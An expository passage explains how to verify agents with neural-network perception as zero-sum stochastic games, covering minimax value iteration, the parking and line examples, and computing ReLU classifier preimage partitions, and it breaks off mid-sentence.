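# Verifying agents with neural-network perception by dividing a continuous state space into finitely many regions

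## What is to be proved, and the ideas needed to follow it

Formal verification proves mathematically, usually with a computer carrying out most of the proof, that a system meets a requirement in every situation its model allows. Many autonomous agents are hard to verify because they combine a neural network with explicit rules. The network turns a continuous situation, such as the positions and speeds of two vehicles, into one label from a short list, and the rules then pick an action based on that label. The label is the agent's *percept*, and the design is usually called neuro-symbolic. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) give the examples of a self-driving car that uses an image classifier for vision and an aircraft controller that consults a neural network to avoid collisions.

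The aim is to find, for each starting state, the average reward that the agent can guarantee whatever its opponent does. The average is taken over chance events, such as a vehicle changing its destination with probability one half, but not over the opponent's choices, which are assumed to be the worst possible for the agent. The opponent may be a real adversary, or it may represent another driver whose behavior we don't want to make assumptions about.

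*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) presents a theory that yields such numbers. Researchers at the universities of Oxford and Glasgow first posted the paper in February 2022, and the journal *Information and Computation* published the final version under the same title in July 2024 (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024).

### Why tests and grids fall short

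Testing leaves almost all positions untried, because positions form a continuum and engineers can run the agent from only finitely many of them, however many opponents they try. The untried positions matter because the agent's behaviour can change abruptly. When the position crosses a border, the percept changes, and the rules may then choose a quite different action. Suppose the network mislabels a sliver that takes up one ten-thousandth of the area. A thousand tests from random positions miss the sliver about 90% of the time. If play could reach the sliver only through a random start, the error would do little harm on average. An opponent who can steer the play there can make it do much more harm, and tests against other opponents may not reveal this.

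A second idea is to lay a fine grid over the space and treat each square as a single state, which works if all points in a square give the same percept. In Yan and colleagues' running example, two vehicles move on a 4 by 4 square and a classifier names the unit cell that each one occupies. One version of the classifier rounds the coordinates up, so its borders are the grid lines. The other is a neural network with ten hidden neurons, trained on labelled positions, and its learnt borders do not line up with the grid. A square that straddles a learnt border contains points with different percepts, so no single point can represent the whole square. Refining the grid makes these squares smaller and more numerous but does not eliminate them.

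One can keep the grid and bound the error it introduces. Yan and colleagues instead divide the space along the network's decision boundaries, which removes the mismatch between the grid and the network, although their numerical experiment used the rounding classifier rather than the network.

### Stochastic games and discounted reward

The mathematical setting comes from *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953), which defined a game that moves between states. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) explains how the game runs. Both players know the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Player 1 receives a reward that depends on the state and the two actions, and player 2 loses the same amount, so the game is called "zero-sum". The next state is then chosen at random, with probabilities that also depend on the current state and the two actions, and the players choose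 again. The newer theory has "concurrent" in its name because the players choose simultaneously. Shapley's game had finitely many states, whereas a position on a road can vary continuously.

A game without an end could pay out an infinite total. To prevent this, each later step counts for less by a discount factor β between 0 and 1. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards along one play, the discounted reward is

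Y = r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

If every reward lies between −M and M, the discounted total lies between −M/(1−β) and M/(1−β). Shapley instead kept the expected total bounded by giving play some chance of stopping at every step, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry explains. If play continues with probability β each time, the expected total equals the discounted total.

The choice of β determines how much later events count toward the discounted value. In the parking example, β is 0.6 and the penalty for a crash is 1,000, so a crash ten steps ahead lowers the sum by about 6. A good discounted value is therefore weak evidence about what happens late in a run.

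A *strategy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probabilities with which a player chooses its actions. (Rules that also look at the past exist, but bring no advantage in these games.) Write E[Y] for the expected discounted reward from state s when player 1 uses strategy σ₁ and player 2 uses σ₂. Two numbers then describe what is at stake in s:

- lower value = sup over σ₁ of inf over σ₂ of E[Y]
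- upper value = inf over σ₂ of sup over σ₁ of E[Y]

Here sup and inf mean maximum and minimum, but they also cover cases where strategies can approach the best result without reaching it. The lower value is the guarantee we want to verify, which is what player 1 can secure by committing to a strategy before player 2 replies as harmfully as it can. The upper value is the level to which player 2 can limit player 1. The lower value never exceeds the upper value, and when the two are equal, their common number is the *value* of the game in that state.

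An example of Renault's shows how much a game's value can depend on β, which measures how patient the players are. Player 1 picks top or bottom while player 2 picks left or right. Top-left gives a reward of 0 and the players choose again. Bottom-right gives 0 at that step and every later one. Either of the other two combinations gives player 1 a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. With rewards scaled by 1−β, so that the total stays between 0 and 1, the value is 1/(1+√(1−β)). This is one half at β = 0, where only the first step counts, two thirds at β = 0.75 and about 0.91 at β = 0.99.

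### Matrix games

A single step of such a game is a *matrix game*: a table with one row per action of player 1, one column per action of player 2, and player 1's payoff in each entry. One small table is enough for much of what follows:

| | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| row 1 | a | b |
| row 2 | b | a |

Let a be larger than b. If player 1 must commit to one row, player 2 can respond with the column that gives player 1 only b, so b is the most player 1 can guarantee. If player 2 must commit to one column, player 1 can respond with the row that gives a. The lower value is therefore b and the upper value is a. Now let both players randomise. If player 1 picks each row with probability one half, player 1's expected payoff is (a+b)/2 whichever column player 2 chooses. If player 2 picks each column with probability one half, that payoff is also (a+b)/2 whichever row player 1 chooses. Player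 1 can therefore guarantee an expected payoff of (a+b)/2, and player 2 can prevent it from being higher, so this is the value of the game. With a = 1 and b = −1, the game is matching pennies, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues work through, and its value is 0.

The minimax theorem says that randomising closes the gap in every finite table. Larger tables need a computation, and the standard one is a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. For the small table, with x₁ and x₂ as the probabilities of the two rows, it reads: maximise v subject to

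ax₁ + bx₂ ≥ v, bx₁ + ax₂ ≥ v, x₁ + x₂ = 1, and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

Each column gives one inequality, because v has to hold whichever column the opponent picks. Adding the first two gives a + b ≥ 2v, so v is at most (a+b)/2, and equal probabilities achieve this bound.

### Why repeated updating settles on one answer

In a stochastic game, each entry of the table is the immediate reward plus β times the expected value of the next state. The state values are what we are trying to find, so Shapley's method starts with a guess for them, solves the matrix game in every state, uses the results as the new guess, and repeats. One round of this is a *minimax backup*.

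Take a game with two states and β = ½. In the state "contest" the players face the table above with a = 4 and b = 2, and play then moves to "rest". In "rest" there is no reward, and play moves back to "contest". If V is the current guess, the entries in "contest" are 4 + ½V(rest) and 2 + ½V(rest), so the backup gives 3 + ½V(rest). In "rest" it gives ½V(contest). The values 4 and 2 reproduce themselves under this update, which makes them a *fixed point*. Starting from zero:

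| Backups done | V(contest) | V(rest) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 1.875 | 0.25 |

The entry for "contest" stays the same every second round, but the largest error over all states halves every round. The largest difference between two value functions over all states is their *sup norm* distance. It is the right measure of error because a guarantee must hold even in the worst state.

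The halving follows from a general argument. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the corresponding entries of their tables differ by at most βd. The value of a matrix game changes by no more than the largest change in any entry. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) explains why in its account of Shapley's proof. A strategy that is optimal in the old table still secures at least the old value minus βd in the new one. The updated guesses therefore differ by at most βd. An update that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1 is called a *contraction*. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, proves the same shrinkage for a single player in a few lines.

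Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction on a complete space (one in which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit) has exactly one fixed point, and that repeated updating converges to it from any start. The fixed point is unique because two fixed points at distance d would have to satisfy d ≤ βd, and since β < 1, d must be 0. None of this requires a finite number of states, but in practice nobody can solve a separate matrix game at every point of a continuum.

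### Borel sets and measurable functions

A continuous state space also raises a subtler difficulty, because some sets of states cannot be assigned a probability. An expected reward is an average, and defining it requires a probability for events such as "the vehicle is now somewhere the strategy tells it to brake". Mathematicians have constructed subsets of a line segment that cannot be given a length, if the lengths of separate pieces must add up and sliding a set must not change its length. If a strategy brakes exactly on such a set, and the starting position is drawn uniformly from the segment, the probability of braking at the first step does not exist, and the expected reward may not exist either.

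The *Borel sets* are the intervals (in the plane, the rectangles) and all the sets you can build from them by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Any polygon is a Borel set. A function is *Borel measurable* if, for every Borel set of outputs, the inputs it sends there also form a Borel set.

Yan and colleagues allow only measurable strategies. Without this condition, the expected reward might not exist when the starting point is random. They also rely on a 1981 theorem of Kumar and Shiau to show that the value exists, and that theorem requires measurable strategies. From a fixed starting point, the expected reward exists for any strategy, because each joint action in their games leads to finitely many possible next states and the expected reward is therefore a sum. An algorithm can meet the condition without extra work, since a strategy that is constant on each of finitely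 many polygons is measurable.

### The classifier

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, forms the weighted sums Wx + b, and applies a fixed function to each sum. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, that function is max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. A classifier ends with one score per label, and the *argmax* is the label with the highest score. A last step often converts the scores to probabilities without changing their order. A fixed rule must break ties, or a state on a border would have no percept.

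Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 5 and two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x−1) and h₂ = max(0, x−3). Label A always scores 1, and label B scores h₁ − 2h₂. The score of B is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 2 at x = 3 and falls back to 0 at x = 5. It exceeds 1 exactly when x lies between 2 and 4. With ties going to A, the percept is A from 0 to 2, B between 2 and 4, and A again from 4 to 5. A *region* is a connected set of points with the same label, so the two labels produce three regions, two for A and one for B.

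With more inputs, the units switch on and off across flat surfaces. Between those surfaces every score is linear, so comparing two scores adds one more flat cut. The regions therefore have flat borders and are made of *polytopes*, shapes defined by finitely many linear inequalities. However many weights the network has, its percept is *piecewise constant*, meaning that it takes one value on each of finitely many regions. A computer can store these regions and their values exactly, and may be able to solve one matrix game per region instead of one per point.

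Two states with the same percept can move to states with different percepts, so the network alone does not determine which states we can group into one region. We therefore first describe the agents, their surroundings and the rewards as one game. We then compute the regions that the network distinguishes and check that the dynamics and rewards keep the number of regions finite as we subdivide them further. After that, we can compute values by repeated backups, or strategies by policy iteration, and work out when to stop and what guarantees hold for the results. Up to that point, the theory assumes that strategies can depend on the whole state, that each step has only finitely many random outcomes, and that the network's inputs are coordinates. Real agents may have only their percepts to act on, face continuous noise and use camera images as input, and each of these needs its own treatment.

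## Writing the system down as a game

A neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game, or neuro-symbolic game for short, is a stochastic game whose state has a finite part and a continuous part. The agents store the finite part, which consists of a small memory (the *local state*) and the current percept. The continuous part is the *environment state*, a vector of real numbers such as positions and speeds. Yan and colleagues define the game for two agents with opposed aims, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues define it for any number of agents. More than two agents can play a zero-sum game if they form two opposed teams, with each team counting as one player.

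### The components

Agent i, where i is 1 or 2, has the following parts:

- A finite set of local states locᵢ and a finite set of percepts perᵢ. One of each makes up the *agent state* sᵢ = (locᵢ, perᵢ).
- A finite set of actions.
- An available-action function Δᵢ, which lists the actions open to the agent in each agent state. If the list is empty, the agent idles.
- A perception function obsᵢ, which computes the percept from both agents' local states and the environment state e.
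- A local transition function δᵢ, which gives the probabilities of the agent's next local state. Its inputs are sᵢ and the joint action α = (a₁, a₂), the pair of actions that the agents have just chosen.

The environment has a set of possible states e and a transition function δₑ, which computes the next environment state from e and the joint action α. A full state of the game is s = (s₁, s₂, e). Two reward functions complete the model, one for being in a state and one for taking a joint action there. At each step, player 1 receives the sum of the two rewards and player 2 loses the same amount.

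The functions Δᵢ and δᵢ take the percept as an input but not e, so the environment can influence an agent's memory and its list of actions only through the agent's network, as in the real system. Strategies are less restricted, because the theory assumes full observation and lets a strategy use the exact environment state.

An aircraft example shows why the perception function also takes local states as inputs. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that gives the pilot one of nine advisories every second. The system has nine networks, and the previous advisory determines which network computes the next advisory. The definition above can express this if δᵢ copies the previous advisory into the local state, where obsᵢ can use it to select the network.

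The same model's available-action function depends on the percept. Under each advisory, the pilot can choose one of two non-zero accelerations or not accelerate. Under "do not climb", for instance, the choices are −9.33, −7.33 and 0 feet per second squared. The local state is the pilot's trust in the system, on a scale from 1 to 4. Following the advisory raises the trust by one level with probability 1 − ε, unless it is already at 4, and ignoring the advisory lowers it in the same way. The parameter ε can differ between the two pilots.

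Since δₑ does not read the local states, any quantity that affects motion belongs in the environment state. In the aircraft model, these quantities are the relative altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The environment state must also contain the network's inputs. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) describes a vehicle approaching a pedestrian, with a network that judges from two successive positions how likely the pedestrian is to cross. The environment state in that model therefore contains the pedestrian's previous position as well as the current one.

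### One step of play

From a state s = (s₁, s₂, e), play proceeds in this order:

1. Each agent chooses an action from Δᵢ(sᵢ) without knowing the other's choice.
2. Chance draws each agent's next local state locᵢ′ from δᵢ(sᵢ, α), independently for the two agents. At the same time, the environment moves to e′ = δₑ(e, α).
3. Each agent's network computes a new percept perᵢ′ = obsᵢ(loc₁′, loc₂′, e′).

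In the aircraft model, the agents observe at the start of the step rather than at the end, so the percept stored when the step ends describes the situation before the move. A reward computed from that percept would lag one step behind. Anyone converting a model from one version of the definition to the other has to check for this lag.

A state is *percept compatible* if each stored percept equals the network's output for that state, that is, perᵢ = obsᵢ(loc₁, loc₂, e) for both agents. The game contains only percept-compatible states, and the third item in the list ensures that play never leaves them, so the two local states and e determine the whole state. If the network mislabels a position, the compatible percept there is still the wrong label, and the agent's rules act on it.

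For a given state and joint action there are only finitely many possible next states. The environment has one successor, the percepts follow from the local states and e′, and only the local states are random. With m₁ and m₂ local states for the two agents, there are at most m₁ × m₂ successors. The probability of each is the product

δ₁(s₁, α)(loc₁′) × δ₂(s₂, α)(loc₂′).

The expected value of the next state is therefore a finite sum, even though the game has uncountably many states. Yan and colleagues keep the environment deterministic for simplicity, but their results also hold if it has finitely many random outcomes. This covers a vehicle that slips with probability 0.1 and then moves half as far, but not a normally distributed gust of wind, which has a continuum of outcomes.

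### The parking example

A red vehicle (player 1) and a blue vehicle (player 2) move on the square [0,4]², which contains two parking spots. The environment state consists of their positions, w₁ = (x₁, y₁) for red and w₂ = (x₂, y₂) for blue. A classifier assigns each position to one of 16 cells (i, j), with i and j from 1 to 4. Both agents use the same classifier, and each agent's percept is the pair of cells that the two vehicles appear to occupy, so there are 16² = 256 percepts.

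The classifier that rounds coordinates up assigns a point on the line between two cells to the left or lower one, as Yan and colleagues state in an earlier version of their paper. So vehicles at (2, 3) and (3.1, 1.7) are in cells (2, 3) and (4, 2). A coordinate of exactly 0 has to count as part of the first cell, because rounding it up would give 0 rather than 1.

Red's local state is the parking spot it is heading for. Blue has a single dummy local state. Each vehicle can go up, down, left or right, and it can also park if its own perceived cell is that of either spot. A move shifts the vehicle by 0.5, unless that would take it out of the square, in which case it stays where it is. The paper does not specify a displacement for parking, but it is presumably zero.

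Only red's choice of target spot is random. Red compares cells rather than exact positions. If blue's cell is closer than red's to the cell of red's target, and the joint action brings both vehicles towards that target, red chooses its next target from the two spots with probability 0.5 each. Otherwise red keeps its target.

Suppose red's chosen spot is in cell (4, 4) and the other spot is in cell (1, 1). Red is at (0.7, 3.4) and blue is at (2.2, 3.6), so the classifier places them in cells (1, 4) and (3, 4), at distances 3 and 1 from the target cell. If both vehicles go right, they reach (1.2, 3.4) and (2.7, 3.6), which are in cells (2, 4) and (3, 4). The game then has two possible next states, each with probability 0.5, which differ only in red's target. If red went down instead, it would not be approaching the spot, and there would be only one next state.

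All action rewards are zero. The state reward depends on the perceived cells:

| Red's perceived cell | Blue's perceived cell | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| not the cell of red's chosen spot | same as red's | −1000 |
| the cell of red's chosen spot | same as red's | 500 |
| the cell of red's chosen spot | different from red's | 1000 |
| not the cell of red's chosen spot | different from red's | 0 |

The discount factor is β = 0.6. Parking does not end the game, and red collects the reward again at every step it spends in the target cell. Reaching that cell and staying there alone gives red a total discounted reward of 1000/(1 − 0.6) = 2500, counted from the moment of arrival. If blue is there too at every step, the total is 1250. Red therefore still benefits from a crash in the target cell, though less than from arriving alone, so a high value in this model does not rule out a crash.

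### Perceived crashes and real ones

The reward for a crash also does not depend on the distance between the vehicles. If red is at (1.99, 0.5) and blue is at (2.01, 0.5), they are 0.02 apart, but the model records no crash because the border at x = 2 puts them in different cells, (2, 1) and (3, 1). If red is at (1.01, 0.01) and blue is at (2, 1), they are 1.40 apart, but both are in cell (2, 1), so red loses 1000 unless its chosen spot is there too. Two vehicles in the same cell can be up to about 1.41 apart, the length of the cell's diagonal.

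This matters more with a trained network, because its mistakes change the reward as well as the behaviour. Suppose, as an extreme case, that training failed and the network assigns every point to the same cell. Red, blue and red's chosen spot would always appear to share a cell, so red would collect 500 at every step. The value would be 1250 in every state, including those where the vehicles are on top of each other, so even a correct proof about this game would be useless.

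The remedy is to define the crash on the true positions. Yan and colleagues' theory permits this, since a reward may depend on the whole state as long as it is piecewise constant. Choose a distance d and set the reward to −1000 whenever all of these hold:

x₁ − x₂ ≤ d, x₂ − x₁ ≤ d, y₁ − y₂ ≤ d, y₂ − y₁ ≤ d.

The inequalities are linear, so together with the limits of the square they define a polytope in the four-dimensional space of environment states. The remaining states split into finitely many polytopes, and the algorithms can work with all of them. Similar inequalities on red's position can define arrival at the chosen parking spot. If the crash rule takes precedence, the penalty for a crash is 1000 even there.

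A rule based on straight-line distance would give the crash region a curved border, which polytopes cannot reproduce exactly. Adding the condition |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂| ≤ √2·d, which stands for four more linear inequalities, turns the square around each vehicle into an octagon. The octagon contains the circle of radius d and extends beyond it by at most about 8%. Some near misses then count as crashes, but since a crash has the lowest reward, this can only lower red's value. Red can therefore guarantee at least as much in the game with the circle as in the game with the octagon.

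The choice of d has to account for collisions within a step, because the model checks positions only at the end of each step. If red is at x = 1 and goes right while blue is at x = 1.5 at the same height and goes left, they swap places. They are 0.5 apart before and after the step, so a rule with d = 0.3 would miss a head-on collision. In one step, the difference between the vehicles' positions changes by at most 1 along either axis. So if they come within c of each other along both axes at some moment, they are within c + 0.5 along both axes at the start or the end of that step. Setting d = c + 0.5 catches every such case, but also penalises some vehicles that pass at a safe distance. A shorter time step reduces the extra 0.5.

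True-position rewards also make the partition finer. With the original rewards, the cuts that separate the percepts separate the rewards too. True-position rewards add new cuts along the surface x₁ − x₂ = d, which is not aligned with the cell borders.

Related models already base the reward on the true state rather than the network's output. In the pedestrian example, Yan and colleagues set a reward of −200 when the pedestrian's actual current position satisfies 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 2.5, while the network outputs only "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" to cross. They also study a pursuit game on a 3 by 3 grid, in which the pursuer's network outputs the pursuer's cell. The pursuer earns 100 at each step when both players are truly in the same cell. With a more coarsely trained network, the pursuer repeatedly misjudged its own location and did considerably worse, because the evader exploited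 the errors. Since the capture rule is the same for both networks, the comparison measures the effect of bad perception.

### The line example

The parking game has four continuous coordinates, which is too many to work out values by hand, but a simpler game on a line has the same components. The environment state is a single number x between 0 and 2. The percept is "right" if x is above 1 and "left" otherwise. A network with one hidden unit can compute this percept. The score for "left" is always 1, the score for "right" is max(0, x), and ties go to "left".

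Both players can choose "stay" or "switch" in every state, and each has a single dummy local state. The next value of x depends on whether their choices match:

| | player 2 stays | player 2 switches |
|---|---|---|
| player 1 stays | 0.8x | 1.2 + 0.4x |
| player 1 switches | 1.2 + 0.4x | 0.8x |

Both formulas keep x between 0 and 2. The reward is 1 in states with percept "right" and 0 in states with percept "left", and there are no action rewards. Player 1 maximises the discounted sum of rewards with β = 0.6, so every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Each joint action has one successor state, so any randomness comes from the players' strategies.

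Player 1 benefits when the choices differ, since x then becomes at least 1.2 and the next reward is certain. Player 2 benefits when they match, but one match may not be enough to change the percept. From x = 1.1, a match leads to 0.88, where the percept is "left". From x = 2, repeated matches lead to 1.6, 1.28, 1.024 and 0.8192, so player 1 collects three more rewards before the percept changes. The exact position therefore matters to both players, even among positions with the same percept.

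### Finding a strategy or checking a given one

Analysts can use the same model to answer two kinds of question. In *synthesis*, both players keep all their available actions, and solving the game produces its value and a strategy for player 1. Yan and colleagues did this for the parking example. The resulting strategy may depend on the exact positions, so only an agent that knows them can use it directly.

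In *verification*, player 1 already has a controller, and the question is how well it does against the worst opponent. Suppose the controller is a fixed rule c that selects one action for each local state and percept. The modeller encodes it by setting

Δ₁(loc₁, per₁) = {c(loc₁, per₁)},

so that player 1 has exactly one available action in each agent state. For red in the parking example, c would be a table with 2 × 256 = 512 entries. The matrix game in each state then has a single row, and the minimax backup reduces to a minimum over player 2's actions. The aircraft model is already close to this form, since each advisory leaves only three accelerations. Removing two of them under every advisory would turn the pilot into a fixed controller.

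With this encoding, full observation gives player 1 no unrealistic advantage, because player 1 has no choices left to make. Only the opponent can use knowledge of the exact environment state, which suits a worst-case analysis. The modeller still has to check the local transition function δ₁, because it takes the whole joint action as input. If the real controller cannot tell what the opponent has just done, δ₁ must not depend on a₂. A controller that remembers earlier percepts needs a separate local state for each possible content of its memory.

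In the line example, suppose the controller follows the rule "stay on left, switch on right". The opponent can compute this choice from x and match it every time. Matching is its best reply because 0.8x is below 1.2 + 0.4x everywhere on the line and both formulas increase with x, so constant matching keeps every later position as low as possible. The controller then earns 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 2.176 from x = 2 and nothing from any x up to 1. The same holds for every other deterministic rule, since the opponent can match it too.

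A controller that tosses a fair coin at each step does better. Whatever the opponent chooses, the two choices differ with probability one half, so the percept is "right" with probability at least one half at every step after the first. The controller secures at least ½ × (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + …) = 0.75 from every starting point.

The timing of the coin toss matters when encoding such a controller. If δ₁ tossed the coin in advance and stored the result in the local state, which then determines the single available action, the opponent would know the result before choosing and could match it, because it observes the whole state, including player 1's local state. Except perhaps at the first step, the encoded controller would be no better than a deterministic one, and its guarantee from x ≤ 1 could drop to 0.

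The correct encoding gives player 1 a single action, "toss", and makes the environment's transition random. After "toss" and either of the opponent's actions, the environment moves to 0.8x or to 1.2 + 0.4x, each with probability one half. The outcome of the toss is therefore determined only after the opponent has chosen an action, as in the original game. If the controller uses different probabilities for different percepts, the encoding needs one such action for each distribution. There are finitely many distributions because there are finitely many agent states.

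## Computing the regions that the neural network distinguishes

To solve the game, a program needs an explicit list of which environment states produce which percept. A label's *preimage* is the set of inputs to which the network gives that label. For a ReLU classifier, every preimage is a union of finitely many polytopes, but the number of polytopes can grow quickly with the number of units and inputs.

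### From on/off patterns to polytopes

In a network with one hidden layer, unit i is on where its weighted sum zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive and off elsewhere. Each unit's state corresponds to a linear inequality in x, so the inputs that share an on/off pattern across all units form a polytope, which may be empty. Each label's score is linear in x on this polytope, so the condition that one label scores higher than another is also a linear inequality. The inputs with a given pattern and label therefore form a single polytope.

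A second hidden layer divides each polytope from the first layer in the same way. Its weighted sums are linear on each polytope, so its units cut the polytope along flat surfaces.

The network in the line example has a single unit, h = max(0, x). Where x ≤ 0, the unit is off, and the scores are 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". Where x > 0, the unit is on, and the scores are 1 for "left" and x for "right". Ties go to "left", so the network outputs "right" exactly when x > 1. The environment's values from 0 to 2 therefore form two regions, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 1 < x ≤ 2.

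The parking classifier has 10 hidden units and two inputs, the coordinates of one vehicle. Ten units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on/off patterns, but most of them cannot occur. Each unit switches along a straight line in the plane. Draw the ten lines one after another. The k-th line crosses the earlier ones in at most k−1 points, which divide it into at most k segments, and each segment cuts one existing piece in two. The k-th line therefore adds at most k pieces, and the total is at most

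1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 1 + 10 + 45 = 56.

Within each piece, each of the 16 labels has the highest score on at most one polytope, so the classifier divides the square into at most 56 × 16 = 896 polytopes.

For n units in one hidden layer and d inputs, the same reasoning bounds the number of linear pieces by 1 + n + C(n,2) + … + C(n,d), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n units. With d fixed, this grows roughly like nᵈ:

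| Hidden units | 2 inputs | 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 386 |
| 20 | 211 | 6,196 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 4,087,976 |

The parking game has four continuous coordinates, but the classifier processes each vehicle's position separately. This gives at most 56² = 3,136 linear pieces, about half of what 20 units on four inputs could produce in general. Dividing these pieces by label gives at most 896² = 802,816 polytopes for each of red's two possible targets. The classifier that rounds coordinates up needs only 16² = 256. A trained network should produce far fewer than its maximum, because some of its lines miss the square and few labels occur on any one piece.

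### The perception partition

The *perception partition* is the coarsest finite Borel partition of the game's states in which all states in a region have the same local states and percepts. It exists for ReLU networks because the two local states determine which network each agent uses, and each network divides the environment states into finitely many polytopes on which its label is constant. For each pair of local states, intersecting agent 1's polytopes with agent 2's gives finitely many polytopes on which both percepts are constant.

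The union of all polytopes that share one pair of percepts may have several connected components. Each polytope is connected and so lies in a single component, so there are at most as many components as polytopes. Each component is a finite union of polytopes and hence a Borel set. Taking these components for every pair of percepts and local states gives a finite Borel partition. It is the coarsest one possible, because a connected set of states with the same percepts cannot extend across two components.

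Yan and colleagues state this result for all piecewise-constant perception functions, but the shape of the regions matters if the two agents perceive differently. Two connected sets of arbitrary shape can overlap in infinitely many separate pieces. For example, the half-plane below a horizontal line overlaps in this way with the area above a curve that crosses the line infinitely often within a short distance. This cannot happen with polytopes, because the overlap of two polytopes is either empty or a single polytope.

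A program can keep the individual polytopes instead of finding the coarsest partition. It then solves some matrix games more often than necessary, but the answer doesn't change. If the network depends on the local state, as in the aircraft system with its nine networks, each local state has its own partition, and the total number of regions is the sum of the numbers in these partitions rather than their product.

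### Points on a border

The points where two labels tie usually have no area, so a random starting position almost never hits them. The tie-breaking rule still matters, because the dynamics can move the state exactly onto such a point. In the line example, a match at x = 1.25 moves the state to exactly 1. The next reward is then 0 because ties go to "left", but it would be 1 if they went to "right". In the parking example, a vehicle that starts at (0.5, 0.5) and goes right lands on the border x = 1 of the rounding classifier.

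The tie-breaking rule can even create a region. Suppose label A always scores 0 and label B scores |x − 1|, which two ReLU units can compute. If ties go to A, the point x = 1 is a region of its own, but if they go to B, the network never outputs label A.

Yan and colleagues break ties in the trained parking classifier by a fixed order of the labels. The classifier therefore chooses a label where its score is strictly higher than every earlier label's and at least as high as every later label's. Programs often store polytopes using only "at least" inequalities, so neighbouring polytopes overlap along their common border. To be exact, a program must also record which polytope the border belongs to. Very close to a border, the running network may still assign a different label from the computed region's, because it calculates with rounded numbers.

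### Curved borders

Older networks often use the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) or the similar function tanh instead of ReLU. Their scores are smooth curves with no linear pieces, and with two or more inputs the border between two labels is generally curved. Yan and colleagues point out that a continuous network is Borel measurable, but continuity alone does not guarantee a finite number of regions. For sigmoid and tanh networks, the number is finite because of a theorem about the exponential function that Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s. The perception partition therefore still exists, but linear inequalities cannot describe it exactly.

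One remedy is to replace each curved activation function with a piecewise-linear one. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, trace this approach to earlier work by Maire, from a time when sigmoids were common. The resulting partition is exact only for the replacement network. If each replacement function stays within δ of the original, then in a network with one hidden layer, each score changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of its output weights. The label is certain wherever the highest score exceeds every other score by more than the sum of the two scores' maximum errors, and uncertain in a band around each border between labels.

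### The cost of exact preimages

*Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) presents a method that works backwards from a label to the inputs that receive it. The method starts with the set of outputs where the label has the highest score, which is defined by linear inequalities Ay ≤ c. If the last layer computes y = Wx + b, substitution turns these into AWx ≤ c − Ab. Going back through a ReLU layer requires one case for each on/off pattern of its units, and each case gives linear inequalities. The method repeats these two steps until it reaches the input.

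In the line example, the network outputs "right" where h > 1. If the unit is off, h is 0, so no inputs satisfy this condition. If the unit is on, h equals its weighted sum, which is x, so the preimage of "right" is x > 1.

Matoba and Fleuret wanted to avoid grids, and they measured how imprecise a grid would be. They divided each of the three inputs of an aircraft network into 40 intervals. In 5.1% of the resulting cubes, the network did not give all eight corners the same label. With 200 intervals per input, the share fell to 1.0%, but the number of such cubes rose from about 3,300 to about 80,000. The number of cubes containing more than one label may be higher, since a border between labels can cross a cube without separating its corners.

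The exact method's weakness is that the number of polytopes can grow exponentially. A ReLU layer with n units can turn one polytope into 2ⁿ, and Forets and Schilling give a worst case on the order of 2ᵏⁿ polytopes for k layers. In a small example in *When to Trust AI* (2023), the backward pass turns four polytopes into 16 at the input layer. Most of the possible polytopes are empty in practice, as Forets and Schilling noticed in experiments with many units per layer, so a program's speed depends heavily on how early it discards the empty ones.

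No algorithm is likely to remove the problem entirely. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024) describes the task of listing every region where a network satisfies a safety property as #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody knows an efficient method for counting them.

Yan and colleagues used Matoba and Fleuret's method to compute the 16 learnt cells of their ten-unit parking classifier. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) timed the method on a similar network with 20 hidden units, which sorts the points of a 2 by 2 square into four parking lots. It took more than 3,100 seconds per label and returned 52 polytopes in total. The number of linear pieces alone does not explain the running time. With two inputs, 20 units produce at most 211 pieces in one layer, or 56²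 = 3,136 in two layers of 10. An implementation that visits only the activation patterns that occur could probably be much faster on networks of this size. With many inputs or several wide layers, the number of non-empty pieces can itself become unmanageable.

### Inner and outer approximations

Bounding the preimage from both sides takes less computation. An *inner approximation* contains only inputs with the given label, and an *outer approximation* contains every input with that label. Both come from *linear relaxation*, which replaces each unit with two straight lines, one below and one above its true output.

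First compute an interval from l to u that contains the unit's weighted sum z for every input in the box under study. If u ≤ 0 the unit is off throughout the box, and if l ≥ 0 it is on throughout, so in both cases its output is already linear. Otherwise the unit is *unstable*, and its output satisfies

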